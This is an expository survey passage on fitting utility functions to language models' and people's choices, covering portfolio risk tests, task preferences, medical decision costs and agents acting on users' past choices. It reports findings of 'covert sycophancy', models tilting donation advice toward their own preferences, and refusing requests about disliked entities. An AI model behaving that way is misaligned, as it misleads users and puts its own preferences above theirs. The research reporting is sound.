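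The match with the logit formula follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any model of this kind, even one trained on gibberish. Like the log-probability reward, which fits any behaviour, it is not evidence of preferences. The scores work as a utility function only if they depend stably on what the options offer, and not on how the question presents them.

### Training in a known utility function

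Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, in per cent. They assumed the utility function

*V* = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

in which a larger β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another has 14% and 40%. The riskier one has the higher utility if β is below about 0.005. All 12 models were risk averse, but their estimates of β ranged from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. With position effects removed, the fitted functions imply that Qwen would take the riskier portfolio 62% of the time and Ministral 38%.

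Nobody can check such an estimate against a person's true utility function, but Buchanan and Foster could do so for a model by training a known utility function into it. They took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model with an estimated β of 0.0091, and trained it until the gap between its scores for A and B matched the gap a chosen β implied. They then estimated β from menus they had not used in training. A target of 0.0045 gave an estimate of 0.00456, and a target of 0.0001 gave 0.000087. Both differences are small, but each exceeds three standard errors.

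The estimator therefore works when the assumed formula is right. It is less certain that the formula describes untrained models. In the seven open-weight models, it explained 89–98% of the variation in score gaps on menus chosen to make the estimates precise, but only 48–71% on menus drawn at random. The estimates of β were similar on both sets, so the formula seems to capture a real tendency, though it also misses a good deal.

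### Where coherence broke down

The models did well on tests that concerned the portfolios themselves. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, every model preferred it. Preference cycles were rare. Every model had a transitivity score of at least 0.96 except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.86.

The models did badly on tests of features that should not matter. Offered two identical portfolios, most of the models strongly favoured one label. To remove this bias, Buchanan and Foster presented each menu twice, swapping the portfolios the second time. Suppose the label A adds 1 to an option's score, and portfolio X is worth 0.4 more than portfolio Y. A's lead over B is 1.4 when X is labelled A and 0.6 when Y is. Half the difference between the two leads is 0.4, which is the difference in value between the portfolios.

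Buchanan and Foster argue that the bias has no economic cost when the portfolios are identical, since the investor gets the same thing either way. But in their own tests of the open-weight models, the bias also affected choices between different portfolios. The models favoured the same position before and after the swap in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally good. In those cases the corrected estimate describes a preference that the model does not act on.

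Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others caused more trouble. Within one menu, the softmax formula guarantees Luce's rule that the odds between two options don't depend on the rest. But a new option changes the text of the question, which can change every score. The average shift multiplied or divided the odds between the original two portfolios by about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. The models' rankings were more stable than the strength of their preferences, so the shifts mattered mainly when two portfolios were close.

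Training a model to have a utility function did not by itself remove this problem. An early version of the model with a target β of 0.0001 fitted the formula almost perfectly on pairs, yet adding a third option still shifted its odds by a factor of about 4.6. The factor fell to about 1.1 only after Buchanan and Foster penalized such shifts during training. An analyst who has recovered a model's utility function from pairs therefore has to test it on larger menus.

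### From hypothetical choices to real tasks

The best-known claim that language models have utilities rests on stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, for example a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and large models mostly behaved as expected utility theory requires. According to Andrews, later stress tests found substantial incoherence, so the strength of this result is disputed.

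A model's answers had no consequences for it. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles that models state with their choices in specific scenarios. For example, a model might state whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then choose whether to divert a trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that both answers are stated preferences because the trolley is also imaginary.

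Wang and colleagues instead made models carry out the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, a model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line and then began the task. There were three kinds of choice:

- a shorter or a longer version of the same task
- one of two questions in the style of the website Quora, from a set of 200 in ten categories
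- one of two work assignments from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations

For the questions and assignments, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra constant for the advantage of being listed first and a mild penalty that kept the scores from growing without limit. They report the scores as Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

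The constant was essential, because without it the estimates would mostly have reflected the order of the options. On the work assignments, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1. The average bias on these assignments was 417 points for models that answer immediately and 101 for those that can reason first.

### Tedium, free time and unwelcome truths

The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Each model made 150 choices per task between a given number of items and twice as many. At equal output lengths, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This gap grew with a model's general capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before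 answering and 0.58 (*p* = 0.10) among the nine that never do.

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion and point out that a wish to save tokens cannot explain it, because the creative tasks used tokens too. But the tedious tasks, unlike the creative ones, had right answers. A longer list of conversions gives more chances to make a mistake, so a model trained to avoid errors might choose the shorter list regardless of how dull the task was. Testing models on a dull task with no right answer would help separate the two explanations.

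In another part of the study, each model wrote 20 pieces on topics of its choice. A language model labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 pieces (84%) "contemplative". Memory was the most common theme, with 38 pieces, followed by attention with 28. The models differed more when they had free time with a computer terminal and web access. For example, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

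Wang and colleagues then had a language model write 20 questions that could have prompted such pieces, and mixed them with 180 questions that people had really asked. Almost every model ranked these "leisure" questions highest, often by hundreds of points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, and all 20 models ranked recommending products and making ethical judgements low. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart, and a 600-point gap means that a model would choose the higher one 97% of the time. The label "leisure" is doubtful, because the questions were designed to elicit text that models already tend to write, and choosing them may be another expression of that tendency.

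A further analysis of 514 questions estimated the effect of single features with the others held constant. The last column converts each effect into the chance of choosing a question with the feature over one at the reference level that is otherwise alike:

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
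| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues use the third row to argue that models show "covert sycophancy", meaning that they no longer flatter users openly but avoid questions that call for an unflattering answer. All 20 models showed this aversion. However, each model labeled which questions call for such an answer, and the labels often differed between models. The experiment also had models choose between two questions, whereas users normally ask one at a time. It therefore does not show that a model would avoid giving an unwelcome answer in normal use.

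The models agreed less about work assignments. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for industries and 0.79 for types of question. Professional, scientific and technical work generally ranked highest and real estate lowest. Wang and colleagues see no obvious reason in the models' training for real estate's low ranking, and suggest that many such preferences are unintended. They had no versions of the models from before the final stages of training, so they could not test where the preferences came from.

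More capable models also had fewer cycles in their preferences between questions (a correlation of −0.67), which supports the earlier result from *Utility Engineering*. Excluding models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. For preferences between work assignments, excluding them weakened it to −0.25, which is not statistically significant. Some of the apparent gain in coherence on work assignments may therefore come from weak models that pick whichever option is listed first.

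### Whether a model's preferences work as incentives

Wang and colleagues liken making a model do the task it chooses to paying people so that they have a reason to choose honestly. The comparison is imperfect because a person who picks the dull task loses an hour to it, but nobody knows whether a model is any worse off for doing one task instead of another. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

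If these dispositions worked like an employee's preferences, promising a model something it likes should make it try harder. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) and, as Wang and colleagues report, found no reliable effect on performance. The models may have been doing their best already, or may have treated the promise as empty. But the result also fits the view that a model's preference determines which of two options it picks but has little effect on anything else it does. Until someone finds such an effect, the fitted scores are safer to use for predicting choices than as a measure of what motivates a model.

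### The costs behind medical decisions

A doctor who orders treatment for a patient who is probably healthy may think that missing an illness is very harmful, or may overestimate the chance that the patient is ill. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst needs to know the doctor's beliefs as well as the decision. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for both. In separate conversations about each patient, a model estimated the probability of an illness and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

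They then fitted a logit model in which each action has an expected cost. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.3. A language model that minimises expected cost will diagnose the illness if its probability is above 70%, rule it out below 7.5% and defer in between. Only the ratios of the costs are identified, as with the weights in any logit model.

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what costs they would use. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best action under its stated costs and under the fitted ones. In the last column, the question also included the probability that the model had given earlier, and the costs were fitted again:

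| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' stated costs made a missed illness worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The comparison between stated and fitted costs is biased towards the fitted ones, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match these same decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which a deferral cost near zero reproduces without revealing much about their preferences. Even so, the stated costs of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less well than picking one of the three actions at random would have.

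The last column appears to support the utility model strongly, but it also exposes a problem, because the fitted costs evidently depend on whether the question contains a number. The added probability was each language model's own estimate from the same evidence, so it should have changed nothing. Instead, the models deferred less, and the fitted cost of deferring rose relative to that of a wrong diagnosis.

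Telling a model which costs to use had mixed results. The fitted cost ratios usually moved in the right direction, but they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. The fitted costs were still useful for predicting how much such an instruction would improve decisions (a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement), but they failed to predict the benefit of supplying accurate probabilities (a correlation of −0.26). The second correlation rose to 0.75 when Yamin and colleagues used costs fitted to decisions made after the probabilities were supplied, which made the result more a description than a forecast. Supplying the probabilities was meant to change a model's beliefs, but it also changed the model's apparent preferences.

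### One utility function or many

A small change of wording can have an even larger effect. When Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio questions in a compact format with the same numbers, the estimated β of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015. The model went from preferring the safer portfolio in the earlier example to being almost indifferent to risk. The estimates for Gemma 4 31B stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings they tried. Letting a model reason before answering did not solve the problem. It roughly halved Llama's β, raised that of Gemma 2 9B, and increased the position bias in all four models tested.

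A model's preferences can also depend on the role its prompt assigns. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 had an average CCEI above 0.997 when dividing budgets between two goods, higher than people in comparable experiments. But a later study found that assigning a model a role such as "biotechnology expert" made it satisfy GARP much less often. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied two open-weight models and found a pattern of internal activity that predicts which task a model will choose and follows its preferences as they change across prompts and situations. The mechanism that ranks the options may therefore stay the same across roles while the ranking changes.

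The fitted functions still carry some information despite these problems. Twenty models from ten providers would not rank types of question so similarly by chance, and after correcting for position bias, no model in the portfolio study chose an option that was worse in both respects. People's choices depend on wording and order too. The evidence supports the claim that a particular version of a model, asked in a particular way about a particular kind of choice, often behaves as if it had a utility function, but the evidence that one function covers all its choices is much weaker. The portfolio and task experiments also forced a choice, which can make an undecided model, like an undecided person, appear to have a preference. Anyone who reports a fitted function should name the model version and the prompt, and refit the function when either changes.

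### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes using the axioms of rational choice to make models more consistent. A computer can generate any number of budget problems, collect a model's answers and calculate 1 − CCEI. Training would then push this number towards zero, without anyone having to judge which answers are good. The method also works for beliefs. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. At those odds, it would pay 30 cents for a bet that returns 50 cents if it rains, and 30 cents for one that returns 50 cents if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both bets gains 10 cents whatever the weather. The penalty can be the largest guaranteed gain per euro staked. The test also includes reworded problems, so a model would be penalised if its answers changed with the wording.

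Andrews has not trained a model this way, and stresses that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible aims. Buchanan and Foster's penalties are a small test of a similar idea, and their results show that improving one kind of consistency does not guarantee the others. In the model with a target β of 0.0045, the penalties made the odds between two portfolios less sensitive to a third. But 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios now produced a cycle, when almost none had before, even though the training also penalised cycles.

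Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, put consistency into the training data instead. They doubt that the CCEI is a good target, because it is sensitive to how an experiment is designed. They also wanted to predict people's choices rather than change a model's own. They trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, on the choices of 40,000 simulated shoppers. Each shopper faced 50 random budgets for three goods and bought random baskets, but the program rejected any that would have violated GARP. Any record of choices that satisfies GARP fits some utility function, so the method covers a wide variety of tastes without needing a formula for any of them.

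Aguiar and Kashaev tested the trained model on 154 real people who had each made 50 choices in an experiment. Given a person's first 35 choices, the model predicted the next one with an average error 31% smaller than before training, and the next 15 with an error 18% smaller. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so the training helped with people who were only roughly consistent. The improvement may not have come from GARP, however, because the simulated shoppers also always spent their whole budget, a rule that the original forecaster would not have learned. Aguiar and Kashaev compared their model with the untrained forecaster and with random guesses, but not with a forecaster trained on shoppers who spent their whole budget and violated GARP.

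## Whether recovered weights should guide decisions

The most modest use of fitted weights is to help the person they came from. One person who attempted this planned to list activities, estimate how much utility a little more of each would bring, divide by the cost, and do more of whatever scored highest. This is a standard rule in economics. Let *MU* be the extra utility from a little more of an activity and *c* what that extra amount costs. Someone has divided her resources as well as she can when

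*MU*₁/*c*₁ = *MU*₂/*c*₂ = …

for all the activities she spends anything on. If two of these ratios differ, she gains by moving a euro from the activity with the lower ratio to the one with the higher.

Suppose another choir evening would bring her 12 units of utility and takes €10 and two hours, while another restaurant meal would bring 15 units and takes €40 and one hour. To compare their utility per euro, she has to convert the hours into euros. If an hour is worth €10 to her, the evening costs €30 and the meal €50. The ratios are 0.40 and 0.30, so she should sing more and eat out less. At €20 an hour, the ratios are 0.24 and 0.25, and the meal is slightly better. An error in her value of time can therefore reverse the advice.

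The rule also assumes that each activity brings less extra utility the more she does of it. Piano lessons may work the other way, with the dullest ones first, and if she followed the rule she would quit before she could play. The rule also fails if activities affect each other, for example because her restaurant companions are friends from the choir. And it only works for activities she can do slightly more or less of. Marriage can't be adjusted this way, which is why a critic of the plan asked what use it was to know that a computer game scores 30 and marrying the right person 1,600.

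Another objection was that the list is never complete, and that numbers for a few activities can't approximate a utility function over a whole life. The reply was that leaving out an activity doesn't affect the comparison between two that are on the list. This is correct if the activities are independent, but the best use of her next euro may be something she never listed. In the discussion of *[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reported dismissing a relationship, a large circle of friends and social hobbies as unimportant, then trying them and enjoying them enormously. A function fitted to this person's earlier choices would have undervalued them too.

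The post itself makes the more fundamental objection that a function modelling someone's current behaviour would imply that she was already perfectly rational. It compares optimising such a function to a falling apple trying to optimise falling. If a function rationalises every choice on record, each chosen option already has the highest utility on its menu, so the function gives no reason to choose differently.

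This objection fails when choices conflict with each other, like the weekly grocery drive and the taxi that implied very different values of time. At least one of those habits must depart from even the best-fitting function. Random utility models can also support advice. If a commuter takes the taxi on 71% of mornings and the bus on the rest, her fitted function ranks the taxi higher, and following it would mean giving up the bus. That is good advice only if her bus rides were mistakes and not responses to something the analyst didn't record. Another commenter pointed out that examining the reasons for past decisions can show what went wrong in them, and the post's author agreed.

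### From "she chose it" to "it is better for her"

A government or a company that acts on other people's weights needs an argument that doing so benefits them. Written out in full, it might run:

1. She chose A when she could have had B.
2. She therefore preferred A to B.
3. Her preference rested on accurate beliefs about A and B.
4. She is better off when she gets what she prefers.
5. A and B are worth the same to her whoever does the choosing.

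It follows that giving her A makes her better off than giving her B. Only the first line is something an observer can record.

The argument that choices reveal preferences, and that people are better off getting what they prefer, fails for a smoker who wants to quit but lights another cigarette. If her preference is whatever she picks, she prefers smoking, but it is doubtful that getting what she prefers makes her better off. If her preference is what she would endorse on reflection, her choice did not reveal it. A video site that fits a utility function to viewing time has the same problem, because it will rank highly whatever people find hard to turn off. *Better AI and Institutions via Thick Models of Choice* lists revealed preference first among six reasons why work on AI is challenging theories that treat people's preferences as given.

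False beliefs cause a different failure. Suppose someone spends €20 a month on a supplement because an advertisement told her it prevents colds, but it does nothing. She wants fewer colds, but an analyst who lists the supplement as a feature will conclude that it is worth at least €20 a month to her, and an adviser who relies on this will keep buying it for her. The analyst could instead estimate what avoiding a cold is worth to her and combine that with the medical facts. The method that Abaluck and colleagues developed for online shoppers has a similar aim, but it works only if some shoppers have seen the hidden feature, so it wouldn't help if everyone believed the advertisement.

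Even a choice made without error may not show what is better for the chooser. In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy, where someone helps others because their suffering makes her feel worse, from commitment, where she does what she thinks is right even though she expects to be worse off for it. A traveller who takes a slow bus to cut her emissions, and gets no satisfaction from it, acts from commitment. Her choice is informed and she would defend it, but it is not evidence that the bus is better for her. An adviser who cares about her welfare should therefore draw a different conclusion from her choice than an assistant who carries out her wishes.

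Economists most often reply that choices are imperfect evidence, but the usual alternative is an official's opinion, and people know more about their own lives than officials do. This is convincing for choosing between a bus and a taxi on an ordinary morning, but less convincing for the smoker, because she herself objects to her choice.

Another reply is to set aside choices that show signs of error and rely on the rest. Someone then has to decide what counts as an error, and behaviour alone isn't enough to tell errors from values. Other kinds of evidence can help. For example, if a shopper fails a quiz about what a supplement does, an analyst has a reason to exclude her purchase that doesn't depend on disapproving of it.

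A third reply defines welfare as getting what one wants. Bernheim and colleagues adopt this view openly, which makes the fourth line true by definition. But the view also counts acts of commitment as benefits to the person who makes the sacrifice. If someone gives up a holiday to nurse a neighbour, it implies that she is better off, when she may have done it knowing that she would be worse off.

### When choosing is part of the experience

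Even someone who accepts this definition may reject the argument's conclusion. Norma splits money equally only because she would feel guilty about keeping it, so she wants a result that she would never choose. Choosing an option gives her feelings, such as guilt, that she would not have if a government gave her the same option. Bernheim and colleagues call this the Non-Comparability Problem.

To state the problem formally, let *U*(*X*, *x*) be her utility when she picks option *x* from menu *X*. Her choice shows that *x* is the best option on that menu. Now add any number *W*(*X*) that depends only on the menu:

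*Ũ*(*X*, *x*) = *U*(*X*, *x*) + *W*(*X*)

Suppose an employee picks the same pension fund whether her employer offers three funds or 30. She may not mind the longer list, or comparing 30 funds may make her miserable. If the length of the list raises or lowers the utility of every fund on it by the same amount, she makes the same choice either way. Her choices therefore can't show whether shortening the list would help her.

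Economists often use choices between menus to infer how making a decision affects someone. If she is indifferent between taking $2 and doing a decision task that reliably pays $3, they infer that making the task's decision is as bad for her as losing $1. But taking the $2 is also a choice and may bring its own guilt or relief. Bernheim and colleagues prove that standard choice data can't test the assumption that it doesn't, and that welfare can't be measured from such data alone without that assumption.

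In their experiment, the assumption looked wrong, because people found sharing money with a partner less attractive when they could opt out, and opting out less attractive when they could share. The usual calculation would be right only if these two effects cancelled exactly, and it typically understated how much people gained from an opportunity to share.

Some economists avoid the problem by asking people how they feel, which can capture the experience of choosing as well as the result. But a decision can bring relief now, regret next week and pride throughout, and the analyst has to combine these feelings into one number. Bernheim and colleagues consider it arbitrary to let that number depend on what each respondent takes "happiness" to mean. They weighted the feelings using estimates from people's choices and found that the standard approach overstated how much people gained from the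 fairer division, sometimes by enough to reverse which division people would rather have received from someone else.

It is less certain how often this matters outside the laboratory. In surveys, people reported that unpleasant emotions led them to put off decisions about money, health and careers, and that they felt similar emotions when just thinking about setting aside time for them. These are only self-reports, but they suggest the problem is worst when the stakes are high. The emotions involved in choosing between a bus and a taxi are probably too weak to change the answer.

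### Giving an agent past choices or instructions

An AI agent that acts for someone often needs only to predict her choices, not to show that they are good for her, as when its job is to book the flight she would have booked. Her instructions may not be enough to predict those choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

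An online experiment tested whether people's past choices would guide an agent better than their written instructions. Each of 267 American adults chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing. Afterwards they chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that these choices would be used to judge the agents. Their bonus came from one randomly drawn lottery choice, which could be theirs or an agent's, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

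The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The table shows how often each source of predictions matched people's new choices:

| Basis for the predictions | Share of new choices matched |
|---|---|
| Agent with no information about the person | 65% |
| Agent with two easy choices | 68% |
| Agent with the person's written instructions | 71% |
| Agent with a description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
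| Agent with all 13 choices | 74% |
| Expected-utility model with logit errors, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The gap between choices and instructions is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001) but small, at less than half a question out of 13. Compared with the uninformed agent, knowing a person's choices improved predictions by 9 points, and knowing her instructions improved them by 6. Two well-selected choices helped as much on average as the instructions, but two easy ones did not. The older method of fitting a utility function did at least as well as the language model, so an agent may not need to be very sophisticated for choices this simple.

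Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. The descriptions that Claude wrote did almost as well as the raw choices, which shows that text can contain the necessary information. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. They also referred more to expected value, whereas people wrote more about the "highest" prize and their "chance" of winning.

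Instructions worked worst for people whose choices departed from expected utility. Under that theory, someone who takes $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40 should also take a 25% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $40, because the second pair just divides both probabilities by four. Many people instead switch to the $40 gamble. For participants who made no switches like this, choices and instructions were about equally good predictors. Each switch, up to the four the test could detect, lowered the match by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices.

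Choices were the better source for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Leaving out ties, only 56% of participants picked the more accurate of their two agents, which is not significantly better than chance. The language model also matters when an agent has both sources. When the sources pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only 49%.

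The experiment favoured past choices in one respect, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Thirteen grocery orders would tell an agent little about how to book a flight, while a sentence about hating long waits might help with both. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues had a language model recommend products using people's past reviews and descriptions of the items, with no further training. Its recommendations were about as good as those of collaborative filtering trained on around a million interactions.

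The two results are compatible. Collaborative filtering uses data on who bought a novel but not on what the novel is like, whereas a review can explain what a buyer liked about it. In the lottery experiment, the agent given past choices also had the features of each option, namely its prizes and probabilities. Reviewers also describe particular things they have already tried, which is probably easier than writing general rules for an agent.

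### Whose preferences an agent follows

An agent may understand what someone wants and still be influenced by its own preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured the preferences of five leading language models, then had them advise simulated users, some of whom had different priorities. All five gave donation advice that leaned towards their own preferences, without being told to act on them. They were also more likely to refuse requests about organisations or other entities they liked less. The researchers found no sign that preferences affected performance on complex tasks, which fits the earlier result on promised rewards. The donation results show, however, that a preference can affect advice even when it has no effect on effort.

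One way to judge an agent is to compare its choices with the person's ranking. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring their Alignment* (2025) calls an agent partially aligned if it never violates the user's strict preferences, and fully aligned if it also respects her indifference. Suppose a traveller likes the tram best and is indifferent between the bus and the taxi. An agent that picks the tram whenever it can, and otherwise always picks the taxi over the bus, is partially but not fully aligned, and its choices could be expensive if she pays her own fares.

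This test requires knowing her ranking. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, instead treats an agent's choices as a mixture of two rules of the kind Luce proposed, in which an option's probability is its score divided by the total score of the menu. One rule has the person's scores *h* and the other the agent's own scores *a*. If the first accounts for a share α of choices, then

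probability that the agent picks *i* = α × *h*ᵢ/(sum of *h*ⱼ) + (1 − α) × *a*ᵢ/(sum of *a*ⱼ)

where each sum covers the options on the menu. Alignment is the similarity of the two sets of preferences. Suleymanov proves that it is identified, apart from exceptional cases, both when an analyst observes the choices of the person and the agent and when the analyst observes only the agent's.

An example shows why several menus are necessary. Let the traveller's scores be 3 for the taxi, 1 for the bus and 4 for the tram, let the agent's own scores be 1, 3 and 1, and let α be 0.8. Between the taxi and the bus, the agent picks the taxi with probability

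(0.8 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.65

An analyst who knows that the traveller herself would pick the taxi 75% of the time still can't tell how far the agent's preferences differ from hers. The 65% could also arise if α were 0.5 and the agent on its own would pick the taxi 55% of the time. But with three options there are four menus, which provide five independent probabilities. If the traveller's scores are known from her own choices, only three numbers are unknown: α and two ratios of the agent's scores.

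Without the traveller's choices, the analyst can look for violations of Luce's rule about odds. In the example, the agent's odds of picking the taxi over the bus are 1.86 to 1 when those are the only options. Adding the tram lowers the odds to 1.55 to 1, with probabilities of 0.34 for the taxi, 0.22 for the bus and 0.44 for the tram. The tram mostly replaces taxi and bus rides chosen by the traveller's rule, so the agent's liking for buses has more influence on the remaining taxi and bus choices. If the agent's scores matched the traveller's, the odds would not change.

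Real agents may violate Luce's rule for other reasons. The language models that Buchanan and Foster tested violated it when they were not acting for anyone, so the cause could not have been mixing a user's preferences with their own. A traveller whose tastes vary from day to day would also violate it. An analyst who has only the agent's choices could therefore mistake sensitivity to the menu for disloyalty. Data on the traveller's own choices would help guard against this mistake.

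### Preferences as a target for AI

Even if an agent follows someone's preferences faithfully, developers still have to decide whether they want it to, and at what stage the preferences should come in. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares building preferences into an algorithm with leaving them to whoever uses its predictions. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor who must either diagnose an illness or rule it out should diagnose it when its probability exceeds 20%. An algorithm that reports only the probability remains useful if the doctor's priorities change. But if doctors often apply the threshold wrongly, building it into the algorithm may be better.

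Economists have also begun to debate the broader question. Gans and Holden (2026) address it in a November working paper, *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the right aims, and revealed preference is only one candidate for those aims.

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel set out the main options for what an AI system could do: what a person instructs, what she intends, what her behaviour shows she prefers, what she would prefer if informed and rational, what is in her interest, or what is morally right. A brief by IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, draws on the same distinctions. If the smoker who wants to quit asks for cigarettes on some days and for help on others, her instructions, behaviour and interest all give different results.

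Gabriel sees revealed preference as inadequate on its own because people sometimes prefer what harms them, sometimes want to control or hurt others, and may learn to want little when they have few opportunities. The last problem is serious for fitted weights. If someone never applies for better jobs because she expects rejection, an agent trained on her history would stop showing them to her. Since people disagree about morality, Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles they could still endorse, without first establishing which moral beliefs are true.

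In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) go further and reject preferences as the basic target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) summarises their account of the dominant approach, which assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying them as fully as possible, and that training AI on preference data is a sound way to make it safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a utility function gives every option a number even when the values at stake have no common measure. They also argue that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory, and that the theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable, which supports Andrews's warning that consistency alone is not enough.

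"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" instead proposes that an AI system follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on those norms. A travel assistant could follow such norms without estimating how much its user values honesty. They might require it to ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket, disclose any commission, and refuse to lie to an airline for the user.

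One problem with this proposal is that the people who negotiate the norms will bring their own preferences, and airlines may bargain better than passengers. Norms also don't remove the need for weights, because the assistant still has to know how much the traveller would pay to avoid a six-hour layover. Her past bookings are a good place to look. The norms could limit what the assistant does with the answer and cover cases where there is no answer. An agent that only maximises a fitted function would pick a gamble even for the undecided participants in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, whereas a norm of asking first would leave the choice to them.
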